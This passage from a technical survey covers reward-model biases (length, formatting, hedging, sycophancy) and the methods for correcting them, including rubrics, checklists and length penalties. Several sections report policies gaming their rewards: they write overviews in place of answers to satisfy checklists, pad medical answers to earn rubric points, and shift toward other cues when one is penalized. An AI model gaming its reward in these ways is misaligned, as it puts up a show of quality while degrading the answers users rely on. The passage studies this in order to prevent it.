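| With quality rewrites and ties | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% | 87.8% |

Part of the gain in the last row may have nothing to do with cues. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a more capable model, wrote the improved and worsened answers, so the reward model could have learned from it what a safe or well-reasoned answer looks like. When a weaker model rewrote the answers, the average was 85.2%. On reWordBench, the new reward model beat the one trained with Liu and colleagues' method on 21 of 23 kinds of alteration. But the two models' accuracy dropped by similar amounts relative to their own RewardBench scores (19.8% and 21.5%), so much of the new model's advantage on altered text comes from being more accurate to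 begin with.

Training a reward model against some cues can also make it rely more on others. OffsetBias was built from FsfairX to be less biased, but its developers did not target lists. It preferred the version with a list in 84% of Zhang and colleagues' pairs, compared with 68.5% for FsfairX.

### Separating quality from presentation inside the model

*ODIN* (2024) was an early attempt to change the reward model's structure. It gives the reward model two outputs, one for quality and one for length, and trains their sum to predict the raters' choices. A second training term pushes the quality score to be uncorrelated with length and the length score to be highly correlated with it. The developer then trains the policy on the quality score alone. Policies trained this way scored better in evaluations for a given length, under two training algorithms.

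Zhang and colleagues adapted the method to bold text and lists, using the term

|correlation(quality score, format count)| − correlation(format score, format count)

where the format count is, for example, the number of list items in an answer. Training makes this term as small as possible. The preference for lists fell from 92.5% to 57%, and RewardBench accuracy held up. For bold text the first attempt went badly. Accuracy on the Chat pairs fell from 98.3% to 84.2%, because bold text is rare and many training batches contained none, which makes the correlation meaningless. Grouping the examples by format, and skipping the term where the format was absent, brought accuracy back to 98.0% and still cut the preference for bold text from 89% to 54.5%.

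As Veitch and colleagues' distinction between invariance and averages implies, forcing a correlation to zero can also remove some of the response to correctness.

Yang and colleagues tried to remove reliance on extrinsic cues without naming the cues. Their reward model divides its internal representation of an answer into two parts and computes the reward from the first part only. A decoder must reconstruct the original representation from both parts, so neither can be empty. A second predictor estimates the raters' choices from the second part, and training changes the representation to make those estimates fail. A penalty limits how much information the first part can hold.

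This arrangement does not identify length as a cue. If length predicts raters' choices in the data, the second predictor could use it, so training should move information about length out of the second part and into the part that sets the reward. Only the limit on information counteracts this.

Yang and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in a dialogue dataset, then tested reward models on pairs in which the phrase was equally common in preferred and rejected answers. Training on the altered data instead of clean data lowered an ordinary reward model's accuracy by 11.4 points and that of Yang and colleagues' model by 1.7 points. The results are better evidence about presentation cues than about sycophancy, which the paper describes as the subject of the test, because the added phrase contains neither agreement nor praise.

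### Overcorrection for length

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the effort to remove length bias had worked. It used school mathematics problems, where an answer can be longer without being more or less correct. Each problem had a correct solution of about 170 words, a wrong one of about 185 words, and a version of the correct one padded to about 480 words. A reward model that judges correctness rather than length should prefer the correct solution to the wrong one equally often, whether or not the correct one is padded.

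None of the five reward models reliably preferred the correct answer regardless of length. The oldest, based on DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the answers were of similar length but usually picked the correct answer once it was padded, so it was rewarding length. The developers of several newer models had selected training data to discourage a preference for long answers, and these models often preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

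Simple corrections for length can overcorrect. Shinoda and colleagues applied a published method that estimates how FsfairX's reward rises with length and subtracts the trend. Accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard set rose from 50% to 80%, but accuracy on the Easy set fell from 88% to 60%, and the average stayed at 71%. The correction had replaced the reward model's bias toward style with a roughly equal bias against it, but a developer who checked only the Hard set would have seen a large improvement.

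The strength of the correction matters too. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) varied the weight of a penalty on information about length. The length bias remained at a weight of 0.1. It was gone at a weight of 10, but RewardBench accuracy had dropped sharply. A weight of 1 gave the best balance.

### Removing a direction from the activations

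Fein and colleagues' own repair works on a finished reward model and needs no retraining. When a reward model reads an answer, its last layer produces a long list of numbers, the activation h, from which a final step computes the reward. To find out how the model represents length, they averaged the activations for padded correct answers, averaged those for concise ones, and subtracted:

p = (average h for padded answers − average h for concise answers), scaled to length 1

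This is the difference-of-means direction. Because the questions and the correctness of the answers match, most of what differs between the averages should be padding. They then removed that direction from every activation before the final step:

new h = h − α × (p · h) × p

Here p · h measures how far the activation h extends along p, and α sets how much of that component to remove, with α = 1 removing all of it.

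Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and the reward was half the first plus the second. If padding raises the first number by 2, a padded answer gains a point. The length direction is then (1, 0), and removing it sets the first number to zero for every answer, so padding no longer affects the reward. The method works whether the reward model favored or penalized length. But if a correct answer also raises each number by 1, correctness was worth 1.5 points before the change and only 1 afterwards. Removing the cue's direction therefore reduces the reward for quality little when the cue and quality lie in different directions, and more when they overlap.

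They seem to overlap little for length. The repair narrowed the gap between padded and concise answers for both kinds of reward model. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The direction also worked on other text, as the correlation between length and the DeBERTa model's reward fell from 0.61 to 0.07 across the RewardBench 2 answers.

The second successful repair was for hedging. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before some answers. A reward model that can tell correct answers from wrong ones should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one and a direct wrong one. All five models scored direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones, and hedging a correct answer cut accuracy by an average of 22.6%. After the repair, the models scored direct answers higher on questions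 they had ranked correctly and hedged answers higher on questions they had got wrong. Removing the general penalty on hedging revealed that the models had some information about when hedging was appropriate.

A related test shows the risk of removing too much. The researchers attached a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and measured how well the confidence level the reward model scored highest correlated with whether the model had the question right. For one reward model, complete removal of the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. For another, complete removal cut it from 0.35 to 0.13, while half removal left it unchanged. The second model's preference for confident statements evidently contained real information about whether it was right.

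The repair worked less completely on a third bias, position. All five reward models favored correct answers in certain places in a list of options, and the repair clearly reduced this for three of them.

Other methods edit the reward model at different points. *HARVE* removes several directions from the weights that turn activations into a reward, rather than from the activations themselves. With a single direction in the last layer and α = 1, editing the weights and editing the activations give identical rewards. *SteerRM* (2026) suppresses format features that it finds with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. *BiasReducer* (2026) trains a similar network on the difference between two answers' activations and ties chosen features to length, sycophancy and confidence.

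Shinoda and colleagues looked for individual neurons whose activity tracked one of five style features, and replaced each neuron's output with its typical value. Editing under 2% of the neurons avoided the swing from one bias to the other, but it barely changed FsfairX's accuracy on the Hard set, which fell from 49.8% to 49.0%. A small reward model from another family improved from 45.7% to 47.6%.

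### Sycophancy and model style

To test sycophancy, Fein and colleagues added a suggested answer to the user's question. They kept only questions whose answers the reward model had ranked correctly without a suggestion, so that favoring a wrong suggestion couldn't be mistaken for reasonable uncertainty about the answer. The table shows how often each reward model favored the user's suggestion.

| Reward model | Suggestion was wrong | Suggestion was right |
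|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |

Removing a direction for agreement couldn't lower the first column without lowering the second or causing other damage, because the method subtracts from every answer whatever the reward model adds for agreement. This uniform change suits padding, which is a fault whether the answer is right or wrong, but agreement is a fault only when the user is mistaken. A repair would have to take into account both whether the answer agrees and whether the user is right, and subtracting one direction can't do that.

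Model style is the other bias that Fein and colleagues class as resistant. For each of ten language models, they compared the probability that model assigned to an answer with the probabilities the other nine assigned to it. An answer that scores high for Qwen, for example, reads like something Qwen would write. They correlated this measure with the rewards. The average correlation was about 0.1 in either direction, but for some language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4, which would account for 4% to 16% of the variation in how answers rank.

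They consider this bias hard to remove because a model's style is difficult to separate from what it says. That also makes it hard to show that the correlation is a bias. If one model writes better answers than the others, a fair reward model will favor answers that resemble that model's. The style test can't rule this out because, unlike the sycophancy test, it doesn't compare answers with a known truth.

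### From test pairs to trained policies

Reber and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how a reward model's sensitivity to a feature affects the policy trained on it. Policies produce answers unlike the rewritten pairs and can discover cues that nobody tested. Removing the reward model's reliance on one cue may also lead the policy to exploit another.

Best-of-n selection gives a first indication of a repair's effect, because the reward model chooses among a policy's actual answers. Fein and colleagues had reward models pick from 64 answers to each mathematics problem. Their length repair reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.076 to 0.007. The share of correct picks rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%, so length bias had caused few of the mistakes.

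Srivastava and colleagues report larger gains. When their reward model and one trained with Liu and colleagues' method each chose from 32 answers, their model's choice won 45% of comparisons and lost 22%. However, GPT-4 judged those comparisons, and Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text in 89.5% of otherwise identical pairs. A judge with this kind of bias can't show whether a method has removed it from a reward model. The mathematics test avoids this problem because it compares answers with known solutions.

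Training results are also mixed. Liu and colleagues trained one policy with their reward model and another with an ordinary one. Against a reference model, the first policy won 52.5% of the time and the second 33.5%, after adjusting for length. Shinoda and colleagues used reward models to label pairs of answers and trained policies on the labels. The largest reward model, with 70 billion parameters, scored 96.6% on RewardBench, and a repaired one with 2 billion scored 89.1%. The policies trained on the two models' labels did about equally well, winning 49.6% and 50.1% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo's answers.

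Yang and colleagues show most clearly that a reward model's accuracy on pairs can be a poor guide to how well it trains a policy. They compared their method with others, including InfoRM, which also tries to filter out irrelevant information. On mathematics, InfoRM's reward model ranked 66.1% of familiar pairs correctly, close to the ordinary reward model's 67.9%. The policy trained with the ordinary reward model went on to solve 67.8% of the problems, while the policy trained with InfoRM fell from 66.9% to 48.0%. The InfoRM policy's reward diverged sharply from its accuracy during training.

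## Training comparisons: rubrics, checklists and automatic checks in place of overall preference

Developers who repair a reward model are still asking which answer is better overall. They can instead ask about quality features one at a time, such as whether an answer gives the right dose, and combine the verdicts using weights they choose. In the earlier example, where the better answer was always a hundred words longer, the preference data determined only the sum of the weights on quality and length. A rubric with no criterion for length nominally sets the weight on length to zero.

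Separate verdicts on each criterion also keep more information than an overall preference. As *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, a developer can work out which of two answers wins from the criteria each one met, but can't recover those criteria from the winner alone.

### From criteria to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe the usual pipeline. A language model reads the prompt and a reference answer, then writes 7 to 20 criteria and labels each by importance. A judge decides whether the policy's answer meets each criterion, and a program combines the verdicts:

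reward = sum of (weight × verdict) / sum of weights

A verdict is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. In the experiments, essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls to avoid 0.9. The policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

One of their medical prompts asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. Full correction would take 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends about 150 because rapid overcorrection is dangerous. The table applies four criteria and their weights from the printed rubric to two invented answers. The long answer recommends all 780 mEq, with headings, a confident tone and full working. The short one gives the formula, the safe dose and the reason for it in three sentences.

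| Criterion | Weight | Long answer | Short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula for the full requirement | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 4 | No | Yes |
| Shows the calculation step by step | 3 | Yes | No |
| Reward | | 8/17 = 0.47 | 14/17 = 0.82 |

A rater who didn't know the safe dose could easily prefer the long answer overall. The rubric prevents this by listing what the judge should look for.

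Attribute-level scoring is a simpler, related method that rates every answer on the same few qualities. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses three reward models trained on people's ratings of whether feedback on a story addresses the main problem, is specific and can be acted on. Their scores correlated at 0.43 with new human ratings of overall constructiveness, compared with 0.38 for a panel of AI judges.

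### Comparisons with overall scores

Gunjal and colleagues trained the same small policy, Qwen2.5-7B, on several kinds of feedback. They tested it on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians.

| What the judge had besides the prompt and answer | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
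| A model's rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A human-written rubric | 34.8% |

The rubric added about eight points when neither the judge nor the rubric's author had a reference answer, and about four when one was available, so part of its benefit comes from telling the judge what a right answer contains. In all three rubric rows, the judge still made an overall judgement, reading the whole list and giving a single mark out of ten. This worked better overall than adding up separate verdicts.

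Training on criteria gave a relative gain of up to 31% on HealthBench over training on a plain mark out of ten, but at most 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. HealthBench also grades answers by criteria, which favours models trained that way.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared checklists with established reward models. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote checklists for 130,000 user requests and scored two answers to each request on every item. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model being trained, learned from the 40% of answer pairs whose scores differed most on any single item. In the table, the InFoBench column shows the share of constraints met, the FollowBench column shows the share of requests with every constraint met, and the other two columns show the share of overall comparisons won.

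| Feedback | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 78.1% | 71.4% | 51.3% | 33.5% |
| Same judge, no checklist | 76.1% | 70.3% | 51.0% | 28.8% |
| ArmoRM reward model | 83.5% | 70.4% | 50.8% | 37.6% |
| Skywork reward model | 82.0% | 69.5% | 55.1% | 44.8% |
| Checklist | 84.1% | 75.3% | 54.6% | 36.2% |

The comparison with the second row is the most informative because the same model judged both. The checklist version also ran small programs to verify some items, but it still reached 73.8% on FollowBench without them, so most of the gain on that benchmark came from the checklist.

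Skywork did much better on AlpacaEval, where it led the checklist by 8.6 points. Adjusting for length cut that lead to 4.4 points, so about half of it may reflect a preference for longer answers. Skywork was also more accurate than the checklist on RewardBench, although training on Skywork's choices lowered the policy's FollowBench score.

Checklists do not always outperform other methods. When Viswanathan and colleagues started from a version of the policy without instruction training, checklist feedback did worse on FollowBench than imitating example answers. *CriterAlign* (2026) tested how well judges predict which of two pieces of code people prefer. Scoring each piece separately against criteria predicted about 50% of the preferences at best, compared with 60% for one overall judgement. A yes-or-no verdict doesn't show when both pieces meet a criterion but one meets it better. Comparing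 the two pieces on each criterion raised accuracy to 62%.

### Open-ended writing

In *Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-32B wrote criteria for each writing request and described each score level. On WritingBench, which scores texts from 0 to 1, a 4-billion-parameter policy improved from 0.681 to 0.863 and an 8-billion-parameter policy from 0.713 to 0.871. Both ended above Qwen3-32B, which scored 0.788.

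The reward was only one cause of these gains. The policies first learned to imitate the best of five texts by the larger model, and they received a rubric with each request, including during testing. Criteria developed in three stages beat criteria written in one step by 0.097, but the gap was the same before and after reinforcement learning. The better criteria evidently helped through the imitated texts and the rubrics supplied with the requests, and there was no sign that they also worked better as a reward.

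Two other trials give cleaner support. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on rubric rewards in several fields. On writing tasks, two AI judges that saw no rubric preferred the trained model's texts in at least 98% of comparisons. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports a small blind comparison in which the researchers themselves preferred the rubric-trained model's story continuations to the original model's by 19 to 1.

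Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, found that a rubric captured only some of an expert's judgement. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 standing in for a human expert, and measured how much of the gain from training directly on the expert's scores could be achieved with less expert feedback. With Qwen3-8B as its own judge, a plain grading prompt achieved 8% of that gain and a rubric based on the expert's critiques up to 35%. Fine-tuning the judge on the full critiques achieved 80% to 100%, but required more critiques. With a reward model trained only on the expert's scores, the stories began to get worse within 200 training steps each time.

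A second task, planning experiments, used a stronger model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as both policy and judge. A rubric achieved about 35% of the possible gain, compared with 39% for the plain prompt. A capable judge may already apply most of the criteria that a short rubric would list.

### Automatic checks

A program can check some criteria without a judge, for example by running unit tests on code, comparing a final answer with the known one, or counting the commas in a text. Gunjal and colleagues point out that an exact-answer reward is a rubric with a single criterion. A program that checks only the final number gives the same result no matter who wrote the solution or how confident it sounds, so it is counterfactually invariant to those cues.

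Incomplete tests can reward bad work. A leap-year function that only checks whether the year divides by four will pass tests on 2023, 2024 and 2028 but be wrong about 2100. In one example from Viswanathan and colleagues, a program meant to check whether a translation was in Spanish gave full marks to gibberish in several languages. The judge without a checklist also gave it full marks, while the judge with one gave it zero. Viswanathan and colleagues average the program's score with the judge's, so a bad response that only one of them scores highly gets partial credit.

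A wrong reference answer does more damage, because every correct solution then scores zero. If 15 of a policy's 16 attempts are correct and the other repeats the error in the reference answer, training reinforces the error.

Checking only the final answer gives full marks for a correct answer even if it came from invalid reasoning or a lucky guess. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes mathematics rubrics that deduct points for spurious steps. It also cites a trial in which automatic checks for closed problems combined with rubrics for open questions worked better than either alone.

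### What the criteria leave out

Listing what an answer should contain is easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) classified the rubric criteria for 500 prompts and found that 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that rewarded an answer for including something. Only 8.6% went to criteria that required the judge to verify a claim or check that something unwanted was absent.

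Researchers trained a policy on medical rubrics with a strong judge, then asked three frontier models to compare its answers with those of the untrained policy. The models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. The untrained policy's answers were shorter, so a preference for longer answers can't explain why the models favored them without the rubric.

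*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a similar reversal in medicine and attributes it to the weighted sum. Under the full bicarbonate rubric, for example, an answer that recommends the wrong dose loses 5 points but can make them up by using the patient's data (3 points) and interpreting the base deficit (2 points). When the researchers edited answers before any training, naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

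One remedy is to group criteria and give credit only if an answer meets every criterion in the group. If the first three bicarbonate criteria form a group, the long answer's reward falls from 0.47 to 0.18 and the short answer's stays at 0.82. The table shows how this and other changes affected the medical policy. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each case. Appropriateness is the score on separate physician-written criteria, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

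| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a condition for failure | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Grouping recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while shorter answers recovered almost none. All the trained policies remained far less appropriate than the untrained one, whose cautious answers met few of the case-specific requirements but rarely buried the main decision. Points still add up across groups, so extra material raises the score. Few criteria penalise that material, so Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation remains relevant.

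The same weighted sum raised appropriateness by 16 points on writing tasks. The researchers could not say why, but they suggest that a writing policy may work new material into the text, whereas a medical policy tends to append it.

Developers can also write criteria for faults they have already seen. *POLARIS* (2026), which trains models to write long stories, derived criteria against clichés and predictable plots by comparing AI-written stories with human ones. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) compares a policy's answers during training and adds criteria for differences that the original rubric missed. Predicting faults seems to be harder. Gunjal and colleagues' policy scored 37.2% whether or not its rubrics included pitfalls written by a model, perhaps because the model missed the important ones.

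### Policies that satisfy the wording

Even a complete rubric depends on a judge to apply it. Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit and measured what share of them, by weight, the whole panel considered unmet. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, that share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%.

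The two judges made similar kinds of mistakes, although the weaker one made about seven times as many. In 36% of cases, the judge credited an answer that met only part of a multi-part criterion. In 35%, it credited something the answer didn't say, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. This suggests writing each criterion as a single, specific requirement, though Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test this.

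In Viswanathan and colleagues' early runs, the policy sometimes exploited the checklist by writing a high-level overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. They therefore added a criterion to every checklist requiring a direct response without irrelevant material, and gave it the maximum weight. *MetaRubric* (2026) tests for unearned credit by deleting the passage that supposedly met a criterion and having the judge grade the response again, and finds that the judge sometimes still gives credit.

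*Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random subset of criteria at each training step, so the policy can't keep optimising for the same list. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training begins.

Developers also need to know when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probable those answers were without it. This gap shrinks as the policy absorbs the rubric's criteria. It closely tracked the panel's scores, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. In training with the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking around the time the panel's scores peaked, even though the weak judge's own scores kept rising. The method needs no outside judge, so it is inexpensive to run throughout training.

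### Biased verdicts on single criteria

A narrow question can give a judge less room to reward style. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) also tells the rubric writer and the judge to ignore length, polish and style unless the task calls for them. But the earlier experiments on strict and detailed prompts give little reason to expect instructions alone to help much.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested judges on criteria that a program could verify. They compared how often a judge wrongly passed a failed criterion in its own outputs and in those of unrelated models. On coding problems, where the criteria were unit tests, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to make this mistake on its own code as on unrelated models' code. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and close to 1 for some other judges. GPT-5 got 97% of all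 its verdicts right, so its ratio compares two small error rates.

The ratio stayed around 14 on the problems that judges as a group found hardest, so GPT-5's failures weren't simply harder for everyone to spot. Even if GPT-5 was repeating its own misunderstandings rather than favouring itself, a judge from the policy's own family could keep passing the policy's typical mistakes during training.

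On a test of simple instructions, such as avoiding commas, only two of the twelve judges showed statistically significant self-preference. Judges showed much more self-preference when asked to pick the better of two outputs than when asked about each criterion. On HealthBench, GPT-5 gave itself a relative bonus of more than four points out of 100, and criteria about communication were more vulnerable to self-preference than those about accuracy. A majority vote of judges from five families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it.

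### Criteria that inherit a model's tastes

A language model that writes criteria may put its own preferences into them. In Gunjal and colleagues' main comparison, rubrics from a model that had a reference answer trained a policy about as well as human-written ones, so this did little measurable harm. Without the reference answer, the policy's score fell by almost four points. The model can also copy errors from the prompt. One of their chemistry questions includes the word "immulcifiers", apparently a misspelling of "emulsifiers", and the rubric gives 4 points for explaining what immulcifiers do.

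Viswanathan and colleagues had the model read answers of varying quality before writing its checklist, so that the items described actual failures. The policy scored 75.3% on FollowBench with these checklists, compared with 72.8% with checklists written from the request alone. The model's tastes still affect the checklist, because the model decides what counts as a failure. This risk is especially high in Writer-R1, where one model expanded the set of prompts, wrote the criteria and example texts, and scored the results. Another AI judge may share that model's tastes, so blind comparisons by people are a better test.

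### What no list captures

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of people's judgement a list can reproduce. The researchers collected 42 prediction tasks, such as predicting which stories readers upvote or which papers a conference accepts, and compared three predictors on each: one using only programs, one using programs and written criteria, and one trained on the full text.

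Written criteria and programs recovered at least 85% of the predictable preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, but only 61% to 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. These are broad averages, and on some mathematics and coding tasks more than a quarter of the predictable preference was not recovered. Correctness checks alone barely predicted which mathematics answers would be accepted by the people who asked the questions, and written criteria, such as whether every step follows, predicted this better.

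Adding criteria improved predictions only up to a point. When predicting upvotes on short stories, the predictor with eight criteria ranked a popular story above an unpopular one 60.7% of the time. With 144 criteria it reached 66.5%, near the estimated ceiling of 66.8% for predictors based on criteria. The predictor trained on the full text reached 79%.

That last figure is hard to interpret, because a model trained on votes can learn extrinsic cues as well as taste. Spangher and colleagues removed the influence of the spurious features they could find, which lowered the estimate to about 73%. Unidentified cues could still explain some of the remaining gap. But when two annotators read texts that the full model scored highly and the criteria scored too low, they often noticed clear writing, a twist or a new idea. These are quality features, although new ideas are hard to anticipate in a criterion.

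The gap also depended on who was judging. Experts' selections were generally easier to capture in criteria than popular votes, and best-of lists of stories showed no gap. A list of criteria may therefore be more useful to a developer for matching an editor's standards than for predicting what a crowd will enjoy.

Rubrics work best when experts can say in advance what a good answer needs and a judge can verify each item, such as a safe dose or a required format. For a short story or a research idea, an overall judgement can reflect strengths that a rubric omits. Overall judgements are useful even when a rubric supplies the reward, because it was the judges without a rubric who noticed that Mahmoud and colleagues' medical policy had become worse.

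## Experiments on models trained against the signal

A developer usually tests a reward model on a fixed set of answers, then uses it to train a policy whose answers keep changing. The fixed set may contain almost none of the answers the policy later learns to give. In the earlier example, training with a weak penalty raised the share of a rare padded answer from 0.1% to 29%. If a developer tests the reward model on 500 answers sampled from the starting policy, there is a 61% chance that none of them is the padded one, so the reward model could pass the test and still reward padding heavily.

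A bigger sample would catch that answer. But training can also produce text that the starting policy would almost never write, like OpenAI's over-optimized summary about the would-be gymnast. To find out what a signal does to a policy, researchers have to train the policy on it and read the output.

### A length penalty that changed more than length

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, did this for one of the simplest repairs, a penalty on length. They trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on the score from a Skywork reward model, minus a charge for every token (a word or part of a word):

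reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and repeated each training run with four random seeds.

| Result after training | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence (0 to 1) | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

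Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty worked. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy on TriviaQA, a free-form trivia test, at the original model's level, so the penalty caused the damage to both.

Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. When a developer removes one cue from the reward, training pushes the policy toward a correlated one. Hedging is probably the link in this case. Phrases like "I'm not entirely sure" take up tokens, and reward models tend to score them lower, as Fein and colleagues' earlier tests showed. The experiment can't separate the effect of the length penalty from that of the reward model's bias against hedging, because dropping a hedge saves tokens however the reward model scores it. The researchers also chose the size of the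 penalty by hand instead of fitting it to the reward model's length bias. Several newer reward models already favor short answers, so the penalty may have created a bias as well as removing one.

A penalty on length could also favor sycophantic answers if they tend to be shorter. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers by eight models to Reddit users whom the forum had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the user's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt. In the Llama experiment, though, the length penalty had no significant effect on sycophancy, so training against one cue doesn't necessarily increase another that is correlated with it.

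### A worked example with two cues

Suppose a reward adds together an answer's length, confidence and quality, with a weight of 1 on each. Measure each trait in standard deviations from the starting policy's average, and assume that the traits follow a joint normal distribution. By the formula for the optimum, training then moves the average of each trait by

shift = (1/β) × sum over rewarded traits of (weight × correlation with this trait)

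where every trait has a correlation of 1 with itself. Let β be 1. In the starting policy's answers, let length have a correlation of −0.5 with confidence, because long answers hedge more, and of +0.3 with quality, because they cover more. Confidence and quality are unrelated. The developer now removes length from the reward.

| Trait | Shift under original reward | Shift with length removed | Effect of the repair |
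|---|---|---|---|
| Length | +0.8 | −0.2 | −1.0 |
| Confidence | +0.5 | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| Quality | +1.3 | +1.0 | −0.3 |

The policy ends up more confident even though the weight on confidence never changed. Under the original reward, encouraging longer answers also encouraged hedging, which limited confidence, and the repair removed that effect. Quality falls because longer answers had also been somewhat better.

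The developer might have tested both rewards beforehand on a fixed set of answers in which the three traits vary equally and independently. On that set, the original reward has a correlation of 0.58 with quality and the repaired one 0.71. The repair looks like a clear improvement. It would look exactly as good for a starting policy with different correlations, even though the result of training could be quite different:

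| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Effect on confidence | Effect on quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The labels come from Lamparth and colleagues, who sort repairs by whether true quality rises or falls and whether any cue other than the target changes. If quality stays the same, they call the repair a neutral substitution when another cue changes and a "silent non-op" when none does. They add a label for repairs whose outcome depends on the data the developer used to estimate the bias, for instance on whether people or language models judged the answers.

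Overcorrection can have two causes. The developer may have subtracted too much, in which case a smaller correction would help. Or the cue may have carried real information about quality, in which case no fraction of the correction improves on the original reward. Lamparth and colleagues recommend trying several fractions of the correction to find out which cause applies.

### What a fixed test can and cannot establish

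Lamparth and colleagues prove the general result with a construction much like this one. They keep the test set, the reward and the repair the same and vary only the starting policy, choosing four policies that lead to the four outcomes in the table. Any score that depends only on the test set, such as ranking accuracy on RewardBench or RM-Bench, is the same in all four cases, so a developer can't use it to tell the outcomes apart. This remains true even if the developer knows the true quality of every test answer or adds new categories of answers to the test.

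The proof shows that a fixed test can be uninformative in this way, but not how often this happens. It also assumes that the test answers don't come from the starting policy. If they do, and β is known, a developer can estimate the effect of training by weighting each answer by exp(r/β). The estimate is unreliable when training favors answers that the starting policy rarely writes, such as the padded answer, which a sample of 500 would probably miss.

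To distinguish the outcomes, a developer needs outputs from two policies, one trained with the original reward and one with the repaired reward. The developer then compares their true quality and how much they show each cue other than the target. Almost by definition, these two comparisons are enough to identify the outcome. In practice, true quality is hard to measure and the cues are hard to list. Even a careful comparison can only rule out substitution among the cues on the list. Comparing averages can also miss changes that cancel out, such as more confidence on hard questions and less on easy ones.

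Lamparth and colleagues suggest a modest version of this check. The developer tries best-of-n selection or a short training run with at least two starting policies from different model families, and reports length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. They also ask developers to report how widely the rewards vary before and after the repair. Halving every reward leaves all rankings unchanged, but it affects training as much as doubling β would.

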